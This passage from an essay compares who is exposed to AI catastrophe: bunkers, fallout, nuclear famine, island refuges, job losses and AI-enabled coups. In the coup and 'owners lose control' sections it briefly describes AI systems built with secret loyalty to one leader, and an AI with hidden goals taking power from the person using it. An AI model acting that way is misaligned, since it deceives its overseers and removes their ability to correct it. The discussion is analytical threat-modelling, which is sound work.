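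Horn's shelter is a plastic bubble that stands inside a garage or barn, with several filters in a row. In *Last Line of Defense*, he expects the first model to sell for $39,000 and house up to four people. That price covers only the shell. In *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000*, he puts the materials for a complete shelter, including food and power, at $46,400, or about $7,700 each for six people. For four people, his figures give about $11,000 each. None of this includes labour.

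Horn estimates that the filters could let through no more than one microbe in 100 trillion if the chance of everyone inside being killed over a year is to stay at 1%. He assumes that four people need up to 160 cubic metres of air a day and that each cubic metre holds ten million microbes, as in the worst dust storms on record. The filters would then face up to a trillion microbes a year. He also assumes that a single microbe could kill everyone inside.

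The best evidence Horn cites is from Cold War plutonium plants, where filters in a row let through about one particle in a trillion on average and one in 10 billion at worst. At those rates, his shelter would let in about one microbe a year on average and 100 at worst. Horn thinks further filtering would close the gap. This is plausible, but he cites no test of it. His assumptions are also deliberately pessimistic, since dust storms don't last all year. A virus that spreads only between people would need far less filtering, and Horn says an ordinary air purifier and some sealant around the windows already provide a fair amount of it.

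Power may be a bigger problem than the filters. A critic in the forum discussion of *Last line of defense* said that if a battery's control unit failed, the pressure could drop and bacteria could enter through a pinhole. Horn replied that the shelter would have backup power and that the occupants could make minor repairs. The critic answered that spare batteries and gaskets also deteriorate, and the factories that make them might have closed. Horn hopes the government will protect utility workers so that the grid stays on. If the grid fails, the occupants need solar panels, batteries and a generator, so even this private form of protection works better in a country with a capable government.

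A shelter also protects only people who enter it before they are infected. In *AI 2027*, the biological weapons spread unnoticed until almost everyone carries them. A banker who went to his shelter after seeing the first deaths on the news would bring the infection in with him.

Masks are a much cheaper defence. *The four pillars*, an essay on protection against engineered pathogens, prices a reusable rubber respirator at $20 to $80, and says it typically blocks at least 99% of particles and works for six months without new filters. At $50 each, 780 of them would cost as much as one of Horn's shells. The essay estimates that protecting 12 million to 45 million essential workers could keep American infrastructure running while everyone else stayed at home. Masks might be too weak if mirror bacteria filled the air outdoors, but they could work well against a disease that spreads from person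 to person.

### Stored food against a supply failure

If a cyberattack cut off power and deliveries for three weeks, a family with three weeks of tinned food, water and medicine would be about as well off as a family with a bunker. Many people in rich countries could afford these supplies, though they would be a serious expense for a poor family in Cairo. Expensive shelters offer more of an advantage if the disruption lasts for months.

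Stored food only helps if people can replace it when it runs out. Holistic News describes an AI researcher, under the pseudonym Henry, who is planning a shelter with food for three years. If large transformers took two years to replace, the power might be back on when he emerged. But if farms had also lost their fertiliser and fuel, harvests might be smaller than when he went in. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, stress that a refuge must be self-sufficient as well as isolated, and treat food and waste as problems it has to solve.

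A large shelter needs staff too. Vivos Europa One, a luxury shelter in Germany, advertises a hospital with operating theatres, according to IMD's *What tech’s survivalist billionaires should be doing instead*. A surgeon would have to get there in time and leave other patients behind. The owner would also need guards, who have their own families, and it's unclear how he would pay them once money had lost its value.

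Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist who has advised rich people on these plans, told Baxter that "successful prepping is a team sport". He meant that starving neighbours would eventually break in. They might not find a hidden store for a while, but a bunker would be harder to keep secret. The girl's family could face hungry strangers too, though it would know most of its neighbours.

### Shielding against fallout

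A private shelter protects against fallout better than against any other hazard, but an ordinary basement protects against fallout nearly as well. A nuclear explosion near the ground throws up radioactive dust, which falls back to earth. Government scientists told Mendoza that the dust takes about 15 minutes to reach people a mile or more away. They estimate that people may need to stay indoors for a day or two.

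People need to shelter from fallout only briefly because it loses its radioactivity quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate falls to a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the rate is 100 units after one hour, it is about 10 after seven hours and about 1 after 49. Someone who spends the first two days behind thick walls avoids most of the danger from fallout.

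The US emergency agency says existing buildings can provide protection, and recommends sheltering in a basement or the middle of a large building. A $500,000 bunker might survive a blast that would flatten the house above it, but further away it adds little protection. The inequality comes mostly from housing. An office cleaner who can reach the basement car park may be as safe as her employer, while a family in a tin-roofed house has nowhere comparable to go.

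### What technology executives have bought

The best-documented shelter belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. Time reports that planning documents obtained by Wired describe a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter on his ranch on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, with its own energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg called it "just like a little shelter" and compared it to a basement, according to Fortune (2024). Hubbard, who says he designed it, told Baxter that it covers about 2,000 square feet, cost $2 million at most, and appears on the plans as a storm shelter.

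Hubbard drew his plans about six years before he spoke to Baxter, so the design may have grown since. A shelter of some kind seems certain, but rumours of a $53 million complex for the end of the world seem exaggerated. There is better evidence about how much land Zuckerberg owns than about what is under it. Fortune (2026) reports that he now holds more than 2,300 acres on Kauai.

The investor Peter Thiel became a New Zealand citizen in 2011, according to Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando* (2026). In 2022, local authorities refused him permission for a partly buried building in the south of the country because it would spoil a protected landscape. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) reports that he intends to flee there if society collapses, but this is a claim about his plans, while his citizenship and the refusal are on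 record.

Sam Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, according to Harrison Dupré. The often-repeated claim that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have "apocalypse insurance" is an estimate by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. It includes people who have only bought a quiet house abroad, and nobody seems to have done an actual count.

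### Why a purchase is weak evidence

The purchase of these shelters is weak evidence that they work, even though the buyers are clever and some of them know a lot about AI. Someone worth $200 billion who spends $2 million on a shelter is spending 0.001% of his fortune, the equivalent of a dollar for someone with $100,000. The shelter would be worth buying even if he thought it very unlikely to save him.

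Buyers also can't learn from experience which bunkers work, because none of those now on sale has been through a nuclear war. The people who know most about bunkers usually sell them, as Hubbard and Horn do.

People who buy bunkers aren't always afraid. Mendoza describes a Californian couple who wanted a house with space for at least eight cars and found one that came with a bunker. They have stored food in it but never spent a night there. Hubbard says some of his customers treat a bunker like a Ferrari in the drive.

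### Famine after a nuclear war

Remote land may be more useful than a bunker because people can grow food on it. This might matter if a race to build superintelligence led to strikes on data centres that escalated into a nuclear war. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the planet for about a decade. Many of the deaths would occur in countries that had not been bombed.

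Models that combine climate, crops and fisheries give these estimates:

| War | Deaths from the explosions | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| The United States and its allies against Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

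The estimates use 2010 populations, which totaled 6.7 billion in the countries covered. They assume that international food trade stops, that people eat half of the human-edible crops normally fed to animals, and that each country divides its food among its people to keep as many alive as possible.

Wealth would not reliably predict who starved. After the war with 500 weapons, the food available would fall by about 79% in the United States and 89% in Russia but only 18% in India, because cooling does the most damage to farms far from the equator. These percentages don't include the harm India would have suffered from the bombing itself. Many African and Middle Eastern countries would also face severe food shortages because they import so much of their food.

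The famine's severity would depend heavily on politics. After the same war, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops they normally feed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, which nobody expects. If some trade continued, rich importers could probably outbid poor ones for grain, and money would matter more than the estimates imply.

After the largest modelled war, most countries could feed fewer than a quarter of their people. Australia is an exception because it grows a lot of wheat, and its yields in the changed climate are higher or only slightly lower. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. The models leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would reduce harvests further, as well as switching to hardier crops and eating new foods such as seaweed, which would help.

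### Islands

The researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have looked for islands where a whole society might survive. New Zealand, Australia, the Solomon Islands, Iceland and Vanuatu are the best placed for a catastrophe that blocks sunlight, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu are much poorer than Switzerland, but a fisherman in Vanuatu might have better prospects in such a catastrophe than a banker in Zurich.

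Surviving a catastrophe on an island requires more than food. New Zealand imports all its petrol and diesel, and without them farmers couldn't run their tractors or get milk to the cities. It also imports most of its machinery and spare parts. As of early 2023, the country seemed to have no plan for such a catastrophe, including for who would get supplies first. Hungry people would probably arrive by boat from Asia, and a country of five million might not be able or willing to feed them all. Boyd and Wilson hope that work on island refuges will encourage countries to prepare.

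Islands can also keep infected people out during a pandemic. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combines 14 international indices to rate possible refuges from 0 to 1. Australia scores highest (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58), though the paper finds weaknesses in all three. Other preparedness indices predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly, so the exact order probably means little.

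*The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) lists how quickly an island can close its borders among the factors that still need study. An American might plan to fly to his New Zealand farm when trouble starts, but if the border closed before he landed, owning the farm wouldn't get him in. Citizenship might, which makes Thiel's passport more useful than his rejected building proposal. An island best protects the people who already live there, since even citizens can be delayed in returning. During COVID-19, New Zealand citizens abroad sometimes waited months for a place in quarantine.

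### Public shelters

Switzerland and Finland have built bomb shelters for nearly their whole populations. *The four pillars* describes these shelters as also able to withstand chemical and biological threats for as long as the food lasts. A banker in Zurich therefore doesn't need to buy a bunker, and the woman who cleans his office has a shelter place too, although she earns a fraction of his salary. A girl in an Azerbaijani village has neither a place in a public shelter nor the money for a private one.

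Public shelters make protection depend more on where people live than on how much they own, and only some countries can afford to build them on this scale. They are close to people's homes, whereas a billionaire with a bunker in Hawaii may be in New York when he needs it. Hubbard says some of his customers solve this by buying a bunker for each of their homes. Neighbours also have less reason to attack a public shelter, because they can use it themselves.

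Most public shelters were built for war, so they suit fallout and bombing better than a two-year pandemic. Packing hundreds of people into one space could spread a disease if anyone arrived infected. *The four pillars* also points out that some people must go out to keep water and power running, and that staying inside is "not a viable long-term strategy".

### How many people, and against what

Few people have private shelters. Exame reports an estimate that the world market for underground bunkers was worth $3.07 billion in 2022. At Hubbard's average price of about $500,000, that would buy about 6,100 bunkers, enough for 61,000 people if each held ten. Ten years of such sales would cover less than 0.01% of humanity. If buyers spent all the money on $20,000 shelters for four people, ten years of sales would cover about 6 million people, or just under 0.1%. Even the largest private communities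 add little to these totals. Vivos xPoint in South Dakota has 575 units for 10 to 24 people each, so it could hold at most 13,800 people.

Switzerland and Finland together have about 15 million people, or 0.2% of humanity. The five islands have about 34 million, or 0.4%. Even if all of them had working protection, which they don't, over 99% of humanity would be without it.

For people who have protection, the benefit is limited mainly by the kind of catastrophe they face. *Islands as refuges for surviving* cites two earlier analyses that found most catastrophes either too small or too large for bunkers to help. Most people outside would also survive a small catastrophe, while a large enough one would eventually kill the people inside too. Bunkers help most when conditions outside stay deadly for longer than people can manage at home but improve before supplies run out. Examples include fallout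 followed by a quick recovery and a fast pandemic that a vaccine ends within a year. Nuclear winter and mirror bacteria would probably last too long.

Suppose the banker has a vulnerability of 0.5 in every survivable catastrophe and that such catastrophes kill 25% of people on average. On the forecasting tournament's median figures, his chance of dying from AI catastrophe by 2100 would be:

| | No shelter | Shelter that halves his risk in survivable catastrophes | Perfect shelter in survivable catastrophes |
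|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.60% | 0.49% | 0.38% |

A shelter that never failed would remove only 27% of its owner's total risk on the experts' figures and 37% on the superforecasters', because the rest is extinction risk, which a shelter would not reduce. Halving the owner's risk in survivable catastrophes would be a good result for a real shelter, because many such catastrophes last too long to wait out in one.

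Better tests could raise or lower these estimates. The critic of Horn's design objected that nobody could tell whether a microbe had got in, since people already carry bacteria. Researchers could instead release harmless tracer particles outside and measure how many enter, although they would need at least 100 trillion particles to prove the level of protection Horn wants. A trial in which families lived sealed in for a year would also show how often parts fail and how often people give up and leave.

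Public spending could increase the number of people protected much faster than private sales. A stockpile of 40 million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, less than the estimated yearly sales of bunkers. If several large, poor countries had such stockpiles and had practised distributing them, far more people would have some protection from a pandemic than now have any kind of shelter.

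## Who is exposed to losing work and power

Some feared AI catastrophes would leave people alive but cause *disempowerment*, the lasting loss of their economic or political power to AI systems or to those who control them. A full pantry or a farm on a remote island can't replace a lost salary or vote. The banker has a good job and a vote in a rich democracy, so he could lose more of this kind of power than the girl, but he also has more savings to fall back on.

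### Why companies and governments need people

Most people live on wages, and companies make what people want mainly because people have wages to spend. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, employers would have no reason to pay people more than the AI cost. Workers would lose bargaining power as well as income, because strikes would no longer disrupt production. A strike by lorry drivers, for example, would not stop deliveries by self-driving lorries.

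Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible scenario in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. High wages in the early years would therefore not prove that workers were safe.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments treat their citizens fairly well partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and staff. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies within about two generations. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them.

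Oil states give some idea of what might happen. Equatorial Guinea has had the same ruler since 1979, and most of its people stayed poor while oil made it one of Africa's richest countries per head. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and remains one. This suggests that the laws and habits a government already has when the money arrives matter a lot.

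People could gradually lose work and power without anyone intending it. Companies and governments would replace workers because their competitors did. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did a third of all work, they would keep some of their bargaining power.

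### Coups without soldiers

People could also lose their political power suddenly, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes. Today even a dictator needs soldiers who obey and officials who turn up for work. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Armed robots built to be loyal to the plotters would have stormed it.

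A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then build that loyalty into the next, until the army's robots had it too. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or hack the army's systems. A coup might not require control of the whole army, because past ones have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces couldn't intervene.

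Americans may be the most exposed to such a coup at first, because the most advanced AI is in their country. They also have more political power to lose than people who already live under a dictator. But Forethought warns that whoever seized the leading AI country might then control the rest of the world. People under existing dictators would also lose a check on their rulers, who would no longer have to worry that the army might change sides.

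These coups would require AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought published the report, but repression requires much less capable AI. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* suggests that AI could give surveillance tools to entrenched elites in poor countries. A government with weak courts and police who already watch its critics could use such tools now, so in the near term people in badly governed countries are probably more exposed to losing what political voice they have.

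### When a loss becomes a catastrophe

Job losses from AI would be a catastrophe if they left very large numbers of people unable to meet their basic needs, with little prospect of recovering. New machines have often destroyed jobs without causing a catastrophe. Power looms impoverished Britain's handloom weavers in the early nineteenth century, but most of the weavers' grandchildren found other work.

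A threshold in dollars doesn't capture the loss of work and power. Americans earn more than $12 trillion a year in wages, so a 1% fall would exceed the $100 billion loss that Saeri and colleagues count as catastrophic. Many ordinary recessions would also meet that threshold.

Kulveit and colleagues' distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment is more useful. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, through shares or government payments, while controlling less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. This could happen if AI companies outbid them for land and energy, or if businesses stopped making things for customers who had no money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs as AI use becomes widespread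 and then can't afford to survive.

People starved in this way in the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps 2 to 3 million. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the main cause was a rise in food prices, which left farm labourers and fishermen unable to afford enough to eat, rather than a shortage of food. Historians still dispute how much food there was, but landless people died at much higher rates than those who grew their own rice.

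Relative disempowerment is harder to classify. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *What will AI do to global inequality?*, a commenter compares people without jobs to retired people in rich countries, who are mostly content if their income is high enough. The comparison seems right about income, but pensioners can vote against a government that threatens to cut their pensions. If AI-enabled rulers paid everyone well but nobody could ever remove them, people would depend entirely on the rulers' goodwill, and it seems reasonable to count that as ruin.

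### Whose jobs are at risk

Generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). Generative AI could also make workers meaningfully more productive in 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% elsewhere. These figures suggest that workers in developing countries are much less likely to lose their jobs to automation and almost as likely to become more productive.

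About one in six of the world's workers live in high-income countries, which makes the world average about 6.1%. Vulnerability to automation is therefore about 2.3 times the world average for workers in high-income countries and about 0.7 times the average for workers elsewhere. For an influenza pandemic, Murray and colleagues estimated that people in high-income countries would be less vulnerable than people elsewhere.

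The early evidence fits the World Bank's estimate. Its *World Development Report 2026* found that ChatGPT had displaced workers much more in high-income countries, and that employment in developing countries had risen in the sectors most exposed to AI. But generative AI mainly does office work. Capable, cheap robots would threaten many more jobs in developing countries.

Losing a job also doesn't always ruin a worker. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* argues that rich countries face more job losses but can soften them with benefits and retraining, which poorer governments often can't afford. The risk of automation is about 3.2 times as high in rich countries, so workers in developing countries are more exposed to ruin only if losing a job is more than 3.2 times as likely to ruin them. That could easily be true of a call-centre worker in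 Manila who supports her parents and has no unemployment insurance, but not of the girl's family if they live off their own land, because they have no wages to lose.

Workers in poor countries could also lose their jobs to machines abroad. The Center for Global Development cites estimates that Bangladesh's garment industry could lose up to 60% of its jobs to automation by 2030. This looks too high for the next few years. Forethought roughly estimates that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, while the minimum wage for Bangladeshi garment workers was about 50 cents an hour in 2024. Even if the cost fell to $1 an hour, as Forethought thinks it might, a robot would have to work twice as fast as a person to be worth buying. Specialised sewing machines are a greater threat, because one machine can replace several people.

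If these jobs disappeared, there might be nothing to replace them. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that poor countries have mostly grown rich by selling the products of cheap labour to rich ones, which would stop working if labour lost its value. India and the Philippines have done something similar with services, which AI also threatens, according to Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*. In one version of the model in Alonso, Berg and colleagues' *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), robots replace only unskilled workers, and a country with many such workers may even suffer a permanent fall in output.

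Even people whose jobs are at low risk of automation could lose their livelihoods because of AI. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, argue that AI systems that decide on loans, insurance and contracts will favour people with digital records. A street trader who deals in cash might be a reliable borrower but get no loan because the lender's system has no data on her. Without the loan she does less business and leaves even fewer records, which weakens her next application. This argument is hypothetical, and lenders in many poor countries already use mobile-phone data to reach people whom banks ignored.

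### A wider gap is not the same as poverty

Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) describes a model by the economists Daniel Björkegren, David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren of how AI might affect rich and poor countries. They divide work into three kinds: work that AI makes more valuable, such as expert judgement and management; work that it can replace, such as translation and routine programming; and low-skilled work, which it affects less. Poor countries tend to have fewer people doing the first kind. If computing power is scarce, companies in rich countries could also price poor countries out, because they can earn more from it and will pay more for it. In about half of the simulations, AI widened the income gap between advanced and developing countries by at least 40%.

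According to e15's Czech commentary *Nerovnost není chudoba*, the gap in the model kept widening even when rich countries gave away 5% of their output every year. Faster spread of knowledge and management practices from abroad did help.

The economist Tyler Cowen objects that the gloomy result comes from odd assumptions, e15 reports. For example, in the model, AI makes legal services in Africa much cheaper but doesn't make farms more productive. The objection is serious because farming is the largest employer in many of the poorest countries, and better weather forecasts or seeds could raise farmers' incomes. Infobae also reports that the price of AI as capable as GPT-3 fell about a thousandfold in three years, so poor countries are unlikely to be priced out of basic AI for long.

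Still, the prediction that rich countries will gain more doesn't depend on this model. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could add more than twice as much growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries, and that better access and preparation probably wouldn't fully close the gap.

Even so, rich and poor countries could both gain. Suppose people in a rich country earn $60,000 a year and people in a poor one earn $3,000, a ratio of 20 to 1. If AI raises those incomes to $92,400 and $3,300, the ratio grows by 40%, to 28 to 1, but people in the poor country are still 10% better off. That might be unfair, but it would not be a catastrophe. It could become one if the richer country's demand raised the world price of grain or fuel by much more than 10%, because prices would then outpace incomes in the poor country, as food prices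 outpaced wages in Bengal.

### Citizens of a leading AI state

Americans may have the best protection against losing their jobs to AI. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that they can vote for politicians who will tax AI companies or slow automation, that the companies' profits add to the American tax base, and that their government oversees who gets access to the best systems. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or regulate. Leicht expects their people to keep getting richer, but more slowly, and to lose nearly all influence over world events. Both the banker in Zurich and the girl would be on this periphery, though the banker would live much more comfortably.

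Rogoff (2025), a former chief economist of the IMF, argues that capital is harder to tax than labour because it can move abroad and its owners are often powerful. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, governments could therefore collect less tax just as more people need help. Countries without AI companies would have even less to tax, and The Argument notes that large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones have little precedent. An unemployed clerk in Ohio might therefore get too little support from Washington, while one in Nairobi would probably get none.

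Citizenship might also protect people's income without protecting their political power. Qatar shares some of its gas wealth with its citizens through free healthcare and well-paid public jobs, but they can't vote out the ruling family. The migrant workers who make up most of the population get far less. A state made rich by AI could treat its own people like Qatar's citizens and everyone else like the migrants, or worse, since it wouldn't need their labour.

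### People who own capital

Owning shares in companies that use AI would partly replace lost wages, because, as Social Europe notes, automation raises the return to wealth. Suppose the banker earns 150,000 francs a year and has a million francs in shares that pay 5%, while the woman who cleans his office earns 50,000 francs and has 20,000 francs in the same shares. If AI eliminated both jobs and doubled the return on shares, their incomes would change as follows:

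| | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | 200,000 francs | 100,000 francs | 50% |
| Cleaner | 51,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 96% |

If a banker and a cleaner in Zurich both lost their jobs to AI, the banker would have to sell his holiday home, but the cleaner couldn't pay her rent without help. Most people are more like the cleaner, since the poorest half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth.

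Capital may protect some people in poor countries better than citizenship protects people in rich ones. Lechuga López and Lara expect elites in the Global South who have money and international connections to remain part of an AI-driven economy while poorer people around them drop out. An investor in Lagos could therefore be safer than a salaried clerk in Zurich, but national income and the World Bank's averages would not show this.

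Some kinds of capital would lose value. A block of flats or a supermarket chain earns little if its tenants or customers have no wages. Farmland is safer because it feeds its owner whatever happens to wages, so the girl's family might be better protected than the cleaner. But many small farmers have no formal title to their land. If a company wanted the family's land for a solar farm to power a data centre, a government that no longer needed their taxes or votes might hand it over.

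### When owners lose control too

Owners might eventually lose their power as well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company that required human approval for every important decision would lose business to faster rivals, so owners would let AI systems decide more and more. In time, the systems might act too quickly, and in ways too complicated, for any owner to follow. A shareholder could still own half of a company but be unable to understand or change what it did.

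Someone who used AI to seize a country could also lose power to it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting this would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If the AI secretly had other goals, it could then take power for itself. Forethought also considers this possible and says such a coup might succeed only temporarily.

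The dictator, the shareholder, the banker and the girl would then all be powerless. Kulveit and colleagues think that disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction. This is a good argument that money can't protect anyone permanently if AI systems escape their owners' control. But exposure would still be unequal, because some people would lose their livelihoods long before others.

Suppose a worker and an investor are both 30 when wages collapse in 2040, owners lose their wealth to AI systems in 2070, and both people live until 2090. The worker would be destitute for 50 years and the investor for 20. An investor who was 60 in 2040 might well die rich. If owners lost their wealth only two years after wages collapsed, the two 30-year-olds would be destitute for nearly the same time, 50 and 48 years. Even then, the worker could starve during those two years, while the investor could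 still buy food.

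## Whether the same risk is the same loss

Even if nobody could hide from a hostile superintelligence, some people would lose more than others if it killed them. Suppose AI gives everyone a 1% chance of dying this year. A 20-year-old who could otherwise expect 60 more years loses 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 years of expected life, or about seven months. An 80-year-old who could otherwise expect 9 more years loses 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 years, or about a month. The younger person loses nearly seven times as much from the same risk.

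Illness matters in the same way. A 20-year-old whose cancer will probably kill her within a year loses at most 0.01 years, or about four days.

### Who could afford the gamble

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses such differences to ask when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. If it went well, new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises the average person's life expectancy whenever:

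**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is 95.7% for the 20-year-old with 60 years left and 99.4% for the 80-year-old. These limits are close because 1,400 years is much longer than either person's remaining life. If the new medicine added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 25% for the 20-year-old and 69% for the 80-year-old.

Old and sick people also can't wait for better odds. If developers spent ten years making the system safer, most of today's 80-year-olds would die before the launch, while nearly all of today's 20-year-olds would live to see it.

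These calculations treat every year as equally valuable. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, so most people probably value the years they already expect more than extra years at the end. One way to allow for this is to raise the number of years to a power below 1. A typical estimate from health economics implies a power of 0.74, which makes the 20-year-old's loss about four times the 80-year-old's ((60 ÷ 9)^0.74).

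Bostrom thinks poor people have less to lose too, because their lives now are harder and superintelligence could improve them more. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, and success would extend that to 60. If success also made life twice as good for one and ten times as good for the other, the first could accept up to a 67% risk of death and the second up to a 93% risk.

This is the weakest part of the comparison. It assumes that a poor person's present life is worth much less to her than a rich person's is to him, but the girl in the village may enjoy her life as much as the banker enjoys his. It also assumes that she would get the new medicine. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might live for 1,400 years. That would raise average life expectancy worldwide by less than five hours.

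### Years left in poor countries

Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. He says the gap in average remaining years is much smaller, because poor countries have so many young people, but does not close. He cites two demographic papers for this but gives no averages.

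The claim looks doubtful for at least some countries. A German of the median age, 45, can expect to live roughly 37 more years. Life expectancy at birth in Niger is about 60, and people who survive childhood usually live longer than that, so someone of the median age there, 15, can expect at least 45 more years. A 1% risk would therefore mean an expected loss of at least 0.45 years for the typical person in Niger, compared with 0.37 in Germany.

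Comparing people of the same age gives the result Bostrom expects. A ten-year-old in Niger probably has fewer years ahead than a ten-year-old in Germany, because the German child is likely to get better healthcare.

### Who counts as worst off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, since the worse off have less to lose and more to gain. But applying it to length of life requires deciding who is worse off, and Bostrom considers four ways to do this.

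Suppose the girl is 10 and can expect 65 more years, and the banker is 50 and can expect 35 more:

| What makes a person worse off | Girl | Banker | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer years left | 65 | 35 | Banker |
| Fewer years lived so far | 10 | 50 | Girl |
| A shorter life in total | 75 | 85 | Girl |
| Being further short of about 70, a full life | 60 years short | 20 years short | Girl |

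Bostrom rejects the view that people are worse off if they have lived fewer years so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just from having lived fewer years.

He finds total length of life more plausible, because it gives both patients an equal claim. In rich countries, he expects people now aged about 80 to have the shortest total lives. Younger people can expect decades of medical progress, and people much older than 80 have already lived longer than most newborns will. Using total length of life would therefore give old people's interests extra weight. In the table, the girl is still worse off than the banker because people in her country die younger, though medical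 progress during her lifetime could change that.

Bostrom also rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that 70 years is a full life. He thinks it appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might cure. But someone seeking compensation for AI risk stands to lose the years she would have had without AI, including an ordinary old age, so the possible cure is irrelevant to her loss. He cites more relevant evidence from a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients evidently valued their time highly, even in hospital.

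### Losses that years leave out

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, adds in the forum discussion that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of life years leaves these wishes out.

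An 80-year-old with nine years left to live would lose much more than those years if everyone died, because he would also lose his hopes for his grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so these concerns roughly cancel out. They may cancel out when choosing a launch date, because old people would want to wait for the sake of the young and young people would want to hurry for the sake of the old. But that doesn't make anyone's loss smaller. Years of life therefore understate what old people lose, especially if humanity went extinct, because nobody they cared about would survive.

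Caring about future people can greatly change Bostrom's results. If the risk of launching now is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in his simplest timing model is about eight months. A commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, and the wait rose to 11 years.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Consent matters more when people stand to lose different amounts. A dying banker might sensibly take a large risk for a chance of a cure, but he would be risking the girl's 65 years as well as his own few months.

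In the discussion, Bostrom says his analysis could inform the choice of when to launch, whoever makes it. He also says that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse a view that counts only people now alive. But his comparison of old and young people's remaining years doesn't depend on that view, and a person could accept the comparison while rejecting everything he says about when to launch.

### The price of a small risk

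Economists often measure risks to life in money, using the *value of a statistical life*, the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives an example in *The Use of Average Damages* (2001). If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million to save one life on average. The value of a statistical life is then $1 million, though none of them has said they would accept death for that sum.

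Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, values reductions in AI risk using the figure of about $10 million that American government agencies assign to an average American's life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $10 million × 0.01 = $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States (about $85,000). Jones suggests that if the risk arose within the next two decades, spending 5% of national output a year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked.

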